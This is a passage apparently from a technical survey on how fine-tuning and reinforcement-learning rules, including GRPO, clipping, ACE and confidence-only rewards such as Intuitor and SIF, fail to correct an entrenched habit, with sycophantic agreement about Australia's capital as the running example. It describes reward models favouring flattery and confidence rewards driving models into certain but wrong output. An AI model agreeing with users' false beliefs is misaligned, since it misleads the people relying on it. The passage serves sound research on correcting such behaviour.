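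With a cutoff of 0.672, the filter would drop the opening token in all three versions of the Sydney model. A choice between two answers reaches that entropy only when the less likely one has a probability of about 0.4. The filter is therefore self-shielding, and the push on that token falls to zero. But the most sycophantic version would seldom write the correction, so the filter removes a signal that was already weak.

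Waiting for entropy to rise at the spared tokens might not help. After 1,360 steps of training the 14-billion-parameter model, 86.7 percent of the high-entropy positions were the same as in the starting model. If this also holds outside mathematics, the starting model largely determines which decisions training can change.

Later papers partly support the filter. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found that successful and failed answers had nearly the same entropy distribution among low-entropy tokens and differed mainly among high-entropy ones. But *Entropy-Gated Selective Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that performance dropped 4.8 percent when low-entropy tokens were reinforced whether or not the answer was right. Its method applies about 11 percent of the usual update to these tokens and makes them less likely after a wrong answer, so it still corrects confident mistakes,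 but more weakly than usual.

Researchers also disagree about which tokens matter. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps" among a model's least probable tokens, while the highest-entropy tokens were mostly formatting symbols and terms such as "sqrt". *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) warns that too much emphasis on improbable tokens can make training unstable, and proposes a measure that combines probability with entropy. *GMTS* (2026), which tries to teach reasoning, drops the tokens with the smallest gradients, whereas Bach and colleagues, who try to preserve safety, avoid examples with the largest.

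### Is the choice to agree a low-entropy token?

How much these rules protect sycophancy depends on the model's entropy at the point where it starts to agree with the user or correct them. Firm factual errors tend to have low entropy. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a system that uses entropy to decide when a model should look something up. Hallucinations generally had higher entropy than correct answers, but common misconceptions did not, and the system skipped the lookup for them. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) found that falling entropy tracked correctness better in instruction-trained models than in base models. Early in the fine-tuning of one base model, the relationship was negative.

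How strongly EAFT corrects the opening of a reply depends on how predictable that opening is. Wang, Shi and colleagues observe that refusals such as "I cannot assist" appear within the first five to ten tokens. A model that always starts with "You're absolutely right" would similarly have low entropy at its first word, so EAFT would weaken the correction of that habit. In mathematics, though, *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found high average entropy at the beginning and end of answers. If conversational replies open in equally varied ways, EAFT would keep much of the correction.

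Multiple-choice tests remove the variety in wording. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) ends each prompt with "My answer is" and compares the probabilities of the letters A to D after an authority has endorsed a wrong answer. Entropy over those four letters would measure how certain the model is of its choice. It can't exceed 1.39, so even a completely undecided model would have a gate of 0.46. Entropy figures for whole conversations are less useful here. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), which studies sycophancy over several turns, uses entropy to describe how varied a model's language is, not how uncertain the model is about the next token.

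Researchers could test this directly by giving a model false claims from users and recording the entropy of the first token in its reply. They would also add up the probabilities of all openings that agree with the claim and, separately, of all openings that correct it. If the model were nearly certain to agree but its wording varied, EAFT could still correct the habit of agreeing. EAFT would largely preserve that habit if one agreeing phrase had almost all the probability.

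Models that reason before they answer may settle on an answer later. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to predict whether a reply would be sycophantic. The probes were right 55 to 68 percent of the time just before the reasoning began, where guessing would give 50, and 73 to 78 percent of the time by the end of the sentence in which the model committed to an answer. This suggests that the answer is often still unsettled when the reasoning starts, although probe accuracy is not a measure of entropy. The final answer could then be a low-entropy token that EAFT barely changes, while EAFT could still correct the earlier steps that lead to it.

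## Reinforcement learning on answers the model samples itself

The fine-tuning rules in the last two sections mostly use demonstrations that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own answers, so training can reward a correction only when the model produces one. Even if the training rule has no confidence weight, the model's probability for the correction still determines how often it is reinforced.

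### Sampling as a confidence weight

Suppose the Sydney model earns a reward of 1 for correcting the user and 0 for agreeing. Its expected reward is then p, the probability that it corrects the user. The derivative of p with respect to the correction's logit is p(1 − p), the same push as under Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT). Here the factor p comes from sampling, because the model samples the correction with probability p, and training raises the correction's logit by 1 − p each time it does.

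Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples a group of answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the answer's probability. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the model succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation for a large group is √(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it raises the overall push toward correct answers from p(1 − p) to √(p(1 − p)). According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), GRPO therefore maximizes the arcsine of √p, which rises more steeply than p when successes are rare.

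In practice, GRPO samples small groups of answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that if k of G answers are right, the strength of the update is exactly √(k(G − k))/G. GRPO therefore gives a group of eight with one correction an update of strength 0.33, however improbable the correction was. If all eight answers agree with the user, the update is zero. When each answer has probability p of being a correction, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one is 1 − (1 − p)⁸, which is about 57, 8 and 0.8 percent for the three versions of the Sydney model.

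The table gives the average push, with the same rough step count as in earlier sections:

| Rule | Push at 0.1 | Push at 0.01 | Push at 0.001 | Steps from 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, no division | 0.09 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 | 51,000 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.032 | 3,200 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 0.21 | 0.026 | 0.0026 | 19,000 |
| Maximum likelihood, groups of eight | 0.51 | 0.076 | 0.0080 | 6,500 |

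All four rules are self-shielding. In very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation cuts the drop from the mildest to the most sycophantic version from ninetyfold to less than tenfold. In groups of eight, the drop is still about eightyfold, because most groups contain no correction to compare the other answers with. When the probability p of a correction is 0.001, a group would need about 700 answers to have an even chance of containing one.

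The last row is for a method from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that maximizes log p instead of p. With unlimited samples, its push would be 1 − p, the same as in supervised fine-tuning. But as *RL2ML* (2026) and *ANCORA* (2026) explain, the estimate used in practice is zero when no sampled answer succeeds, which scales the average update by the chance of at least one success.

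Groups without a contrast are also common elsewhere. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44 percent of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect. A variant called DAPO discards such groups and samples other prompts instead. This saves computation, but for the most sycophantic model it would discard the prompt about Sydney 99 percent of the time and fill the batch with prompts the model already answers correctly some of the time.

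### When every likely answer earns the same reward

The same problem arises with rewards other than 0 and 1. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the expected gradient on a prompt is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation across the policy's own answers, raised to the power 2/3. The constant depends on the answer length and the network. The bound holds even when the average reward is very low. The paper names reversing an existing behaviour as one of two common situations in which a vanishing gradient would cause trouble.

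Varied wording preserves much of a correction's weight under Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning, but not in reinforcement learning on sampled answers. Ten equally likely ways to agree all earn the same reward, so the standard deviation of the rewards stays near zero.

Razin and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many prompts started with low rewards that hardly varied. On one of these, NarrativeQA, the change in a prompt's reward during reinforcement learning correlated at 0.48 with the starting standard deviation of its reward, compared with 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning.

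Poor sampling could have caused this, so they also built classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the expected gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time on inputs with a small reward standard deviation, while supervised fine-tuning reached it quickly. For a simplified linear model, they prove that training time grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the standard deviation with reinforcement learning, but only as the logarithm of its inverse with supervised fine-tuning. The gap in the Sydney example, 51,000 steps against 400, has the same cause. Their experiments predate GRPO, which divides by each prompt's standard deviation and so removes part of the problem when groups are large.

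Clipping can slow rare corrections further. GRPO inherits it from an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), to which the gradient bound also applies at the start of each round. Training often takes several steps on one batch of sampled answers, and clipping stops pushing a rewarded token up once its probability exceeds a set multiple of its value at sampling. Clipping has no effect on the first step, when the probability hasn't changed yet, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes. *BandPO* (2026) points out that a fixed multiple allows only tiny absolute increases for improbable tokens. With a limit of 1.28, a correction with a probability of 0.001 can rise only to about 0.00128 in one round. Reaching 0.5 therefore takes roughly 25 rounds in which the correction appears, compared with seven from a starting probability of 0.1. Pushing down the agreeing answers can't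 make up for this, because lowering an answer with a probability of 0.999 barely moves the logits.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the tokens that clipping blocked most often in rewarded answers during a GRPO run on Qwen3-4B-Base with this limit. Many were common words and symbols, but the top 50 also included "Wait" and "Instead", which could easily start a correction.

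### Sycophancy as a covariance

A human preference reward may favour agreement, in which case training makes sycophancy worse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They start from the optimal policy given in the section on DPO, which reweights each answer of the base policy (the reference model) by w = exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. (Their own beta is the inverse of the one used here.)

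Let g be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for one that doesn't. Writing E for an average over the base policy's answers, the trained policy agrees with probability E[gw]/E[w]. Subtracting the base policy's rate, E[g], gives

change in agreement = (E[gw] − E[g]E[w]) / E[w] = Cov(g, w) / E[w]

Training therefore increases sycophancy exactly when agreement goes together with high values of w among the answers the base policy gives. Now suppose the base policy corrects the user with probability p, and let w average m₁ over agreeing answers and m₀ over corrections. Then E[gw] = (1 − p)m₁ and E[w] = (1 − p)m₁ + p·m₀, so

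change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / E[w]

When β is large, w is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is about p(1 − p)/β times the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting.

The reward determines the direction of the change, and p(1 − p) limits its size. Shapira and colleagues conclude, reassuringly, that a reward favouring flattery hardly affects a model that is confident of its facts. It also follows that a reward favouring honesty hardly affects a firmly sycophantic model, because p(1 − p) is the same at p = 0.999 and p = 0.001. The model's answers change most on prompts where p is near 0.5.

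This protection disappears when the tie to the base policy is weak, because E[w] also depends on p. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a correction by m₀/m₁, whatever the starting odds. If the reward is 1 for a correction and 0 for agreement, a beta of 1 raises the correction's probability only from 0.001 to 0.0027, but a beta of 0.1 raises it to 0.96. But the covariance formula describes a policy trained to the optimum, and a real run with groups of eight could end long before reaching it.

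Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favor agreeing with the user over being accurate, using factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored them with three public reward models. The answers supporting the user had the higher average score on 30 to 40 percent of prompts, and this share was similar for reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Some of the difference in scores may reflect style, since the two instructions also produce different tones.

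They then sampled several answers per prompt from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the starting model. These tests support the predicted direction but not the p(1 − p) factor. Testing that factor would require sorting the prompts by how often the starting model agrees and comparing how much sycophancy changes in each group.

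Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in sycophancy is β·log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. They derive this but don't test it, though they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement signal when choosing among sampled answers reduced sycophancy. The penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, and at its smallest it only restores the base policy's rate of agreement. A model that agreed 999 times in a thousand before training would still do so afterwards. A larger penalty would push the model toward honesty, but it would still rely on the rare samples in which the model disagrees.

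### Can training go beyond what the model could already sample?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach answers that the starting model would practically never give. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. If training only makes the starting model's existing solutions more likely, the starting model should match the trained model when k is large.

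*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concluded that all the reasoning paths of the trained models were already present in their base models. The base models could even solve some problems that the trained ones no longer could. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), GRPO improved a fine-tuned model by 2.1 points at 64 tries on tasks that combine two operations, but the advantage was gone by 512 tries. GRPO produced no detectable gain on tasks with three or four operations.

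The drop at large k may be a side effect of training for too long. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, first-try accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable early in training, but more problems stopped being solvable. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

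That last result shows that failures alone can be useful if the rule punishes them even without a success for comparison, but this might not hold for a firm habit. In the Sydney example, punishing an agreement raises the correction's logit by only p, which is 0.001 for the most sycophantic version. If there are several ways to agree, the squeezing effect described earlier moves most of the lost probability to whichever is already most likely.

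Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities, in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a small model on single steps of a symbol-rewriting puzzle, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The full solutions to harder problems exceeded the output limit, so the model had to combine steps. With 1,024 tries, the pretrained model solved 17.5 percent of 80 held-out problems and none of the 32 hardest. After GRPO, the model could solve problems of the hardest kinds within 16 tries, although training had included only the three easier levels. The result also held for Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits.

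Imitating the model's own successful answers worked faster at first but levelled off. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that imitation also copied invalid shortcuts that appeared in successful answers, whereas GRPO lowered the probability of steps that were more common in failed answers to the same prompt.

Other studies also suggest that reinforcement learning does more than sharpen the base model's distribution. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a model learned arithmetic patterns that training had left out and that the base model very rarely applied to the right puzzles. A search agent in *KARL* (2026) did better in two tries than its base model did in 16, though 16 is a small budget for this kind of test. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that sharpening the base model's distribution without training it didn't consistently reproduce the gain on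 competition mathematics. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) argues for sharpening, but it reports that pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent, where pure sharpening should have left it level or lower.

Part of the disagreement is about what a model must be able to do before reinforcement learning starts. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning built new combinations only in models that already had the component skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that having the component skills wasn't enough. Its models learned to solve chains of three to five problems if the demonstrations had included chains of two, but made no progress otherwise. That result conflicts with a 2025 experiment, summarized in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), in which a model that knew two functions separately learned to apply one to the other's result.

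The dispute matters less for sycophancy. A correction with a probability of 0.001 appears at least once in 1,024 samples 64 percent of the time, so both sides would count it as within the model's reach. Telling a user that the capital is Canberra also requires no new combination of skills. The obstacle is the small number of samples drawn in training. The experiments are still relevant because they show that success on easier problems can spread to harder ones that produce no reward at first. Cases of mild sycophancy, where the model sometimes corrects the user, could serve as the easier problems.

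### Punishing errors that have become more likely

GRPO gives every wrong answer in a group the same penalty when rewards are 0 or 1. In February 2026, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, proposed a larger penalty for errors that training has made more likely. Their method, the Asymmetric Confidence-aware Error Penalty (ACE), multiplies the advantage of a wrong answer y by

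1 + α·log(1 + e^s), where s = log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Here α sets the strength, and s measures how much the policy's probability for the answer has grown relative to the reference model's. With α at 1, the multiplier is 3.13 for s = 2, 1.69 for s = 0 and 1.05 for s = −3. Correct answers keep their ordinary advantage. Xu and colleagues had noticed that, during ordinary GRPO, a substantial share of wrong answers became much more probable than under the reference model. They suspected these errors were crowding out other lines of reasoning.

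They trained three models on mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved:

| Model | First try: GRPO | First try: ACE | 32 tries: before training | 32 tries: GRPO | 32 tries: ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 73.4 | 74.2 | 93.5 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 69.4 | 70.1 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 91.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 52.9 | 54.1 | 84.8 | 79.3 | 81.5 |

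ACE's first-try gains are about as large as the uncertainty between runs, but its gains at 32 tries are clearer. On the Qwen models, ACE more than recovers what GRPO had lost at 32 tries, while on Llama it recovers less than half. Adding ACE to DAPO raised the scores at 32 tries by 1.2 to 1.7 points.

Whether the gain comes from targeting overconfident errors is less clear. In practice, Xu and colleagues divide s by the number of tokens. If a 500-token answer has become seven times as likely as under the reference model, its s is only 0.004 and its multiplier is 1.695, almost the same as for an unchanged answer. For long answers, ACE may mostly just make every penalty about 1.7 times as large. Targeting may still account for some of the gain, because a version that gives no extra penalty when s is zero or less scored 93.1 percent at 32 tries on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, between GRPO and the full method.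 A run with a constant multiplier of 1.69 would help show whether targeting matters.

ACE measures overconfidence relative to the reference model, so it does little about an error inherited from that model. If the policy agrees with the user exactly as often as the reference model does, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and s is 0. Any error whose probability is unchanged gets a multiplier of 1.69, whether that probability is 0.999 or 0.1. As training starts to correct the habit of agreeing, s turns negative and the multiplier shrinks. For single-token answers, it is 1.41 by the time agreement has fallen from 0.999 to 0.5.

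The extra penalty would have little effect on the Sydney model. ACE multiplies the advantage, which is zero in a group with no correction, so it changes nothing there. In a group with one correction and seven agreements, nearly all the push toward correction comes from rewarding the correction. At p = 0.001, the larger penalty on agreement increases that push by less than 0.1%.

The method fits better when reinforcement learning itself creates the bad habit and the reward correctly marks it as wrong. It could also help with an inherited habit if the reference model predates the habit. If that earlier model agreed with the user 30 percent of the time, a single-token agreement with a probability of 0.999 under the current model would have an s of 1.2 and a multiplier of about 2.5. Xu and colleagues instead suggest replacing the reference model with an average of recent checkpoints, which would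 contain the same inherited habit.

### Making a rare answer common first

Developers can raise a correction's probability before reinforcement learning begins, rather than wait for the policy to sample it by chance. A short supervised stage seems to be the most effective way to do this. On NarrativeQA, Razin and colleagues got an average training reward of 0.10 from reinforcement learning alone and 0.54 when supervised fine-tuning came first. With 1 percent of the labelled inputs and 40 percent of the supervised steps, they got 96 percent of the reward reached after the full supervised stage.

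The Sydney example shows why a short supervised stage is enough. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the correction's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 in about 240 steps, and GRPO with groups of eight then needs about 320 more to reach even odds. GRPO alone needs 19,000. But the supervised stage must not also be self-shielding. DFT is, and it would need about 50,000 steps to raise the probability from 0.001 to 0.1.

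Prompting can supply the corrections. Shapira and colleagues obtained their accurate answers by telling the model to put factual accuracy first and to say when the user was wrong. A developer could collect such answers and train the model to give them without the instruction. This works if training treats the answers as demonstrations. If training instead treats them as samples and corrects for where they came from, it weights each answer by its probability without the instruction divided by its probability with it. If the instruction raises a correction's probability from 0.001 to 0.9, the weight is about 0.001, so the shielding returns.

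Exploration bonuses have worked less well. Razin and colleagues tried sampling at higher temperatures, which flattens the policy's probabilities, and adding a reward for entropy. Neither improved the training reward on NarrativeQA, probably because most of the added variety in open-ended text is useless. Raising the temperature might work better for sycophancy, because correcting the user is a more natural alternative answer. Doubling the temperature raises the probability of the Sydney correction from 0.001 to 0.03, and the chance of seeing at least one in a group of eight samples from 0.8 to 22 percent.

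*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) recommends starting with easier problems, on the grounds that a model needs some outside structure before it can learn from rewards on problems where none of its samples are correct. For sycophancy, a developer might begin with users who sound unsure of their claim and move on to insistent ones once the model reliably corrects the first group. As in the supervised stage, the developer must know which prompts contain a false belief and notice that the model almost never objects to them. The average training reward may not reveal this, because a few prompts with no successes hardly change it in a large batch.

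## Training in which confidence is the reward

Every rule so far changes how strongly an outside label or reward affects the model. Some developers use no outside label or reward and instead reward the model for being confident, mainly because checking answers is expensive. This is the limiting case of confidence-based weighting, since nothing in the training corrects a bad habit.

### Three rewards that need no judge

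Intuitor, a method from 2025, uses self-certainty, the average distance of the model's next-token predictions from uniform, as its only reward. If pₜ is the prediction at position t of a sampled answer and |V| is the size of the vocabulary, then

self-certainty = average over t of [−(1/|V|) Σ log(|V| · pₜ(v))]

The inner sum runs over every token v. Intuitor trains with GRPO, so an answer becomes more likely if its self-certainty is above the group's average, whether or not the answer is right.

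Entropy minimization rewards predictions with low entropy or, in another version, answers with a high average log-probability. Majority voting samples several answers to a question, treats the most common final answer as correct, and rewards the answers that match it.

Applying self-certainty to the Sydney example takes some care. The score depends on the prediction and not on the token drawn from it, as *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* points out. One-token answers to the same prompt therefore all earn the same reward, and subtracting the group's average cancels it. But training can also raise the score directly, by following its derivative. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this moves each answer's logit in proportion to its probability minus 1/n, where n is the number of possible answers. The table gives the push on the correction's logit,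 where a minus sign means that training makes the correction less likely:

| Probability of the correction | Self-certainty, followed directly | Entropy minimization | Majority vote, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.40 | +0.20 | +0.21 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.21 |
| 0.01 | −0.49 | −0.045 | −0.026 |
| 0.001 | −0.499 | −0.0069 | −0.0026 |

All three rules reinforce whichever answer starts with a probability above one half, so a model would learn to do more reliably what it already usually does, whether that is correcting the user or agreeing. Majority voting pushes the sycophantic versions about as hard as a truthful reward would under GRPO, but in the wrong direction, because agreement wins nearly every vote.

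With longer answers, Intuitor can favour even an opening the model rarely uses, if very predictable text follows it. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* for an artificial model that writes two tokens. The first token is B with probability 0.80, C with 0.19 or W with 0.01, and only C is right. The model is unsure of the second token after B, surer after C and surest after W. Training on self-certainty first moves probability from B to C, which raises the chance of a right answer from 19 to about 52 percent. It then moves probability to W, and the chance of a right answer falls to zero while self-certainty keeps rising. The text after a stock phrase of agreement is probably more predictable than the explanation a correction needs, so Intuitor would probably favour agreement, though nobody seems to have measured this.

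### Early gains and later collapse

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained several small models on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers to each. The table shows the percentage of MATH500 problems solved when self-certainty was the reward:

| Model | Before training | 20 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 |
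| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2 | 63.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 49.6 |

Three of the four base models improved at first, and two of those then fell below their starting point. Only the model already specialized in mathematics kept improving. The choice of reward also mattered. With an entropy reward, Qwen3-4B still scored 78.8 percent at step 80, while Qwen2.5-3B broke down before step 40.

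At least part of the early gain came from better formatting and had little to do with reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B began with 291 right answers, but 31 were not in the required format. After 20 steps it had 289, all but one in the right format. After 40 steps it had 261 right answers. (The paper's text gives 235, which is the number of wrong answers.) Over 80 steps, Qwen3-1.7B's answers came to use words such as "but", "wait" and "perhaps" about a third less often. A model would need the same words to reconsider its agreement with a user.

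The instruction-trained model, which started with low entropy, did not improve. To test whether entropy was the reason, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues averaged the parameters of a base model and its instruction-trained version in different proportions. Mixtures with a starting entropy of 0.49 or more improved clearly under self-certainty training, while those at 0.44 or less hardly improved.

Lu and colleagues report a more extreme collapse. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor, the model's average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80, while its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell from 73.4 percent to zero. The accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also fell to zero, and its self-certainty rose from 33.3 to 36.0 between steps 20 and 40. In another of their comparisons, accuracy with Intuitor fell only from 69.7 to 62.7 percent.

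Simple changes to the method didn't prevent the collapse. When Lu and colleagues discarded 10, 20 or 40 percent of the answers at random, final accuracy was 0, 3 and 15 percent respectively. Rewarding only the two most certain answers in each group of eight raised peak accuracy to 75.9 percent, but final accuracy was 6.1 percent. They ran each variant once.

The decline was slower in programming. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 problems. With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy on new problems peaked at 15.2 percent around step 50 and fell to 9.3 percent by step 200. When the reward came from real test results instead, accuracy reached 15.4 percent at step 100 and didn't collapse.

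### Why training on confidence makes it less informative

These rewards keep working only if the model is more confident in right answers than in wrong ones at the start and remains so as it changes. Lu and colleagues note that training on self-certainty, a score meant for choosing among finished answers, relies on the score remaining useful as the model changes.

The programming study tested this assumption by comparing the certainty of correct and incorrect programs. Training on self-certainty raised certainty for both, so the two groups' certainty overlapped more than it did after training on real test results. The study's other three confidence rewards had the same effect. A model can become more certain in many ways that don't involve being right. By step 100, average answer length had fallen from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, depending on the reward, and repetition had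 increased at least seventeenfold. In some longer runs, answers instead grew until they filled the length limit.

Lu and colleagues give an example in which the model had to add up the divisors of 284. Late in training, it computed that 284 divided by 2 is 142, left 142 off its list, and then checked the incomplete list repeatedly. This response had an average self-certainty of 101.6, compared with 93.7 for an earlier checkpoint's correct response. Repeated checking makes text more predictable, so rewarding self-certainty can favour it even when the model misses its error.

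As answers become more alike, a later outside reward also has fewer differences between them to reinforce. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* trained self-certainty models for 40 more steps using real test results as the reward. Accuracy reached 15.1 percent when this training began from step 50 of the earlier stage, about the same as without that stage, but only 12.0 percent when it began from step 105. A model trained on entropy for 105 steps recovered to 14.8 percent, so the damage isn't always lasting, and 40 steps may be too few to tell when it is.

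### Rewarding only broad agreement among certainty scores

Lu and colleagues propose Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), which still uses only the model's own certainty but demands more before giving a reward. It works as follows:

1. Sort the tokens of each answer from most to least certain, and average their self-certainty in ten windows of 100 tokens spread across this ranking.
2. Compare every pair of answers to the same prompt. An answer beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight windows.
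3. Give a reward of 1 to any answer that beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 to the rest.
4. Leave out answers shorter than 550 tokens, and skip groups in which every reward is the same.

They trained three models for 115 steps and averaged accuracy over 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. The SIF scores are from the end of training, while the other methods' scores are from the checkpoint that did best in validation:

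| Model | Before | Intuitor | Majority vote | SIF | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 35.6 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

SIF avoided the collapse and beat Intuitor on every model, though majority voting remained ahead on Llama. On both Qwen models, SIF also beat training on the true answers, which is hard to explain if its benefit comes from identifying right answers. Near the end of training, 73.3 percent of the answers it kept were right, only slightly more than the 71.1 percent of all sampled answers that were right. The minimum length doesn't fully explain the benefit either. In one comparison, adding it to Intuitor raised final accuracy from 62.7 to just 65.2 percent, while SIF reached 72.7 percent.

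SIF would do little to reduce sycophancy. Training would skip most replies about Australia's capital, because few of them reach 550 tokens. In longer conversations, SIF's votes would still come from the model's certainty, which can be high throughout a sycophantic answer.

### Training that settles in the wrong place

A confidence reward can also make a failed run look finished. In the Sydney example, the push from entropy minimization fades as the correction's probability approaches zero, just as it would if the model were approaching perfect honesty. *Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studies the general case, in which training settles or continues normally while the result stays away from the real objective.

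They prove that it can happen in a simple case. Suppose training follows the slope of a bowl-shaped loss L(θ) plus an error b, and b approaches a nonzero constant. With a suitable step size, training converges to the point where the slope of L equals −b instead of to the bottom of the bowl. For instance, if L is ½(θ − 3)² and b is 1, θ settles at 2 instead of 3. The error may depend on the learner's state, as long as it converges when the learner does.

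Their experiments cover three settings, each with a fixed error and one that is meant to respond to the learner:

- **Simulated robots.** They trained a one-legged robot to hop, then subtracted 1 from every reward. After a million further steps its true score had fallen from 3,193 to 1,862. In the other version they reversed the sign of each advantage with a set probability. At 0.7 the score fell to 49, but at 0.3 a two-legged robot improved.
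- **Image classification.** A small mark added to every training image of a car lowered accuracy on unmarked cars from about 90 to 62 percent after 50 passes. In the other version they changed half the car labels according to the network's predictions, replacing right predictions with the likeliest wrong class and confirming wrong ones. Average accuracy ended between 23 and 50 percent, with large differences between runs.
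- **Arithmetic word problems.** They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers 1.25 times too large for questions about percentages and ratios. The training loss fell from 0.237 to 0.007 while accuracy on such questions fell from 67 to 6 percent. In the other version, the model's own answers helped decide which labels stayed wrong. Accuracy fell to 13 percent.

These results show that a falling loss is not evidence of a correct result, but they are weaker evidence about errors that reinforce themselves. Reversing advantages at random doesn't depend on what the robot has learned, and Zhang, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't show the robots' training had converged. In the arithmetic test, fixed wrong labels did at least as much damage as labels that changed in response to the model. In another test, a network used its own predictions to relabel the training images it was least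 certain about after every pass. After 50 passes it had relabelled about 70 percent of the images, yet its accuracy on cars was still 92 percent. The network was accurate to begin with, so most of its labels were probably right. This fits the condition that confidence must track correctness from the start.

The experimenters also tested how to correct an error once a model has settled on it. In a simulated search for the best material, 19 models had come to prefer the wrong one of two regions. Ten extra observations at random locations corrected none of them, while five from the neglected region corrected all 19. The experimenters already knew which belief was wrong, and a developer correcting sycophancy would need to know that too.

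### When there is an outside label but the model sets its weight

Most alignment training uses outside labels, so only part of this evidence applies to it. If a rule such as Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) gives a correction almost no weight, the direct effect is to leave the habit it targets roughly unchanged, whereas a confidence reward strengthens the habit. The collapse in answer length also seems specific to rewards that score a model's own text, because a demonstration specifies what the model should write. None of these experiments measured how a model treats its users.

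*Less Data Approximates More* (Ma, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyTuning, which trains a model on both verified answers and its own self-certainty. For each question with a verified answer, HyTuning measures how much the model's confidence in its own answer grows with each step of reasoning. The more it grows, the more weight HyTuning shifts from the verified answer to the self-certainty reward, up to a set limit. Trained this way with only part of the labelled data, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.1 percent on three cybersecurity tests and one general test, compared with 49.4 percent for Intuitor and 47.8 percent for imitating the verified reasoning alone.

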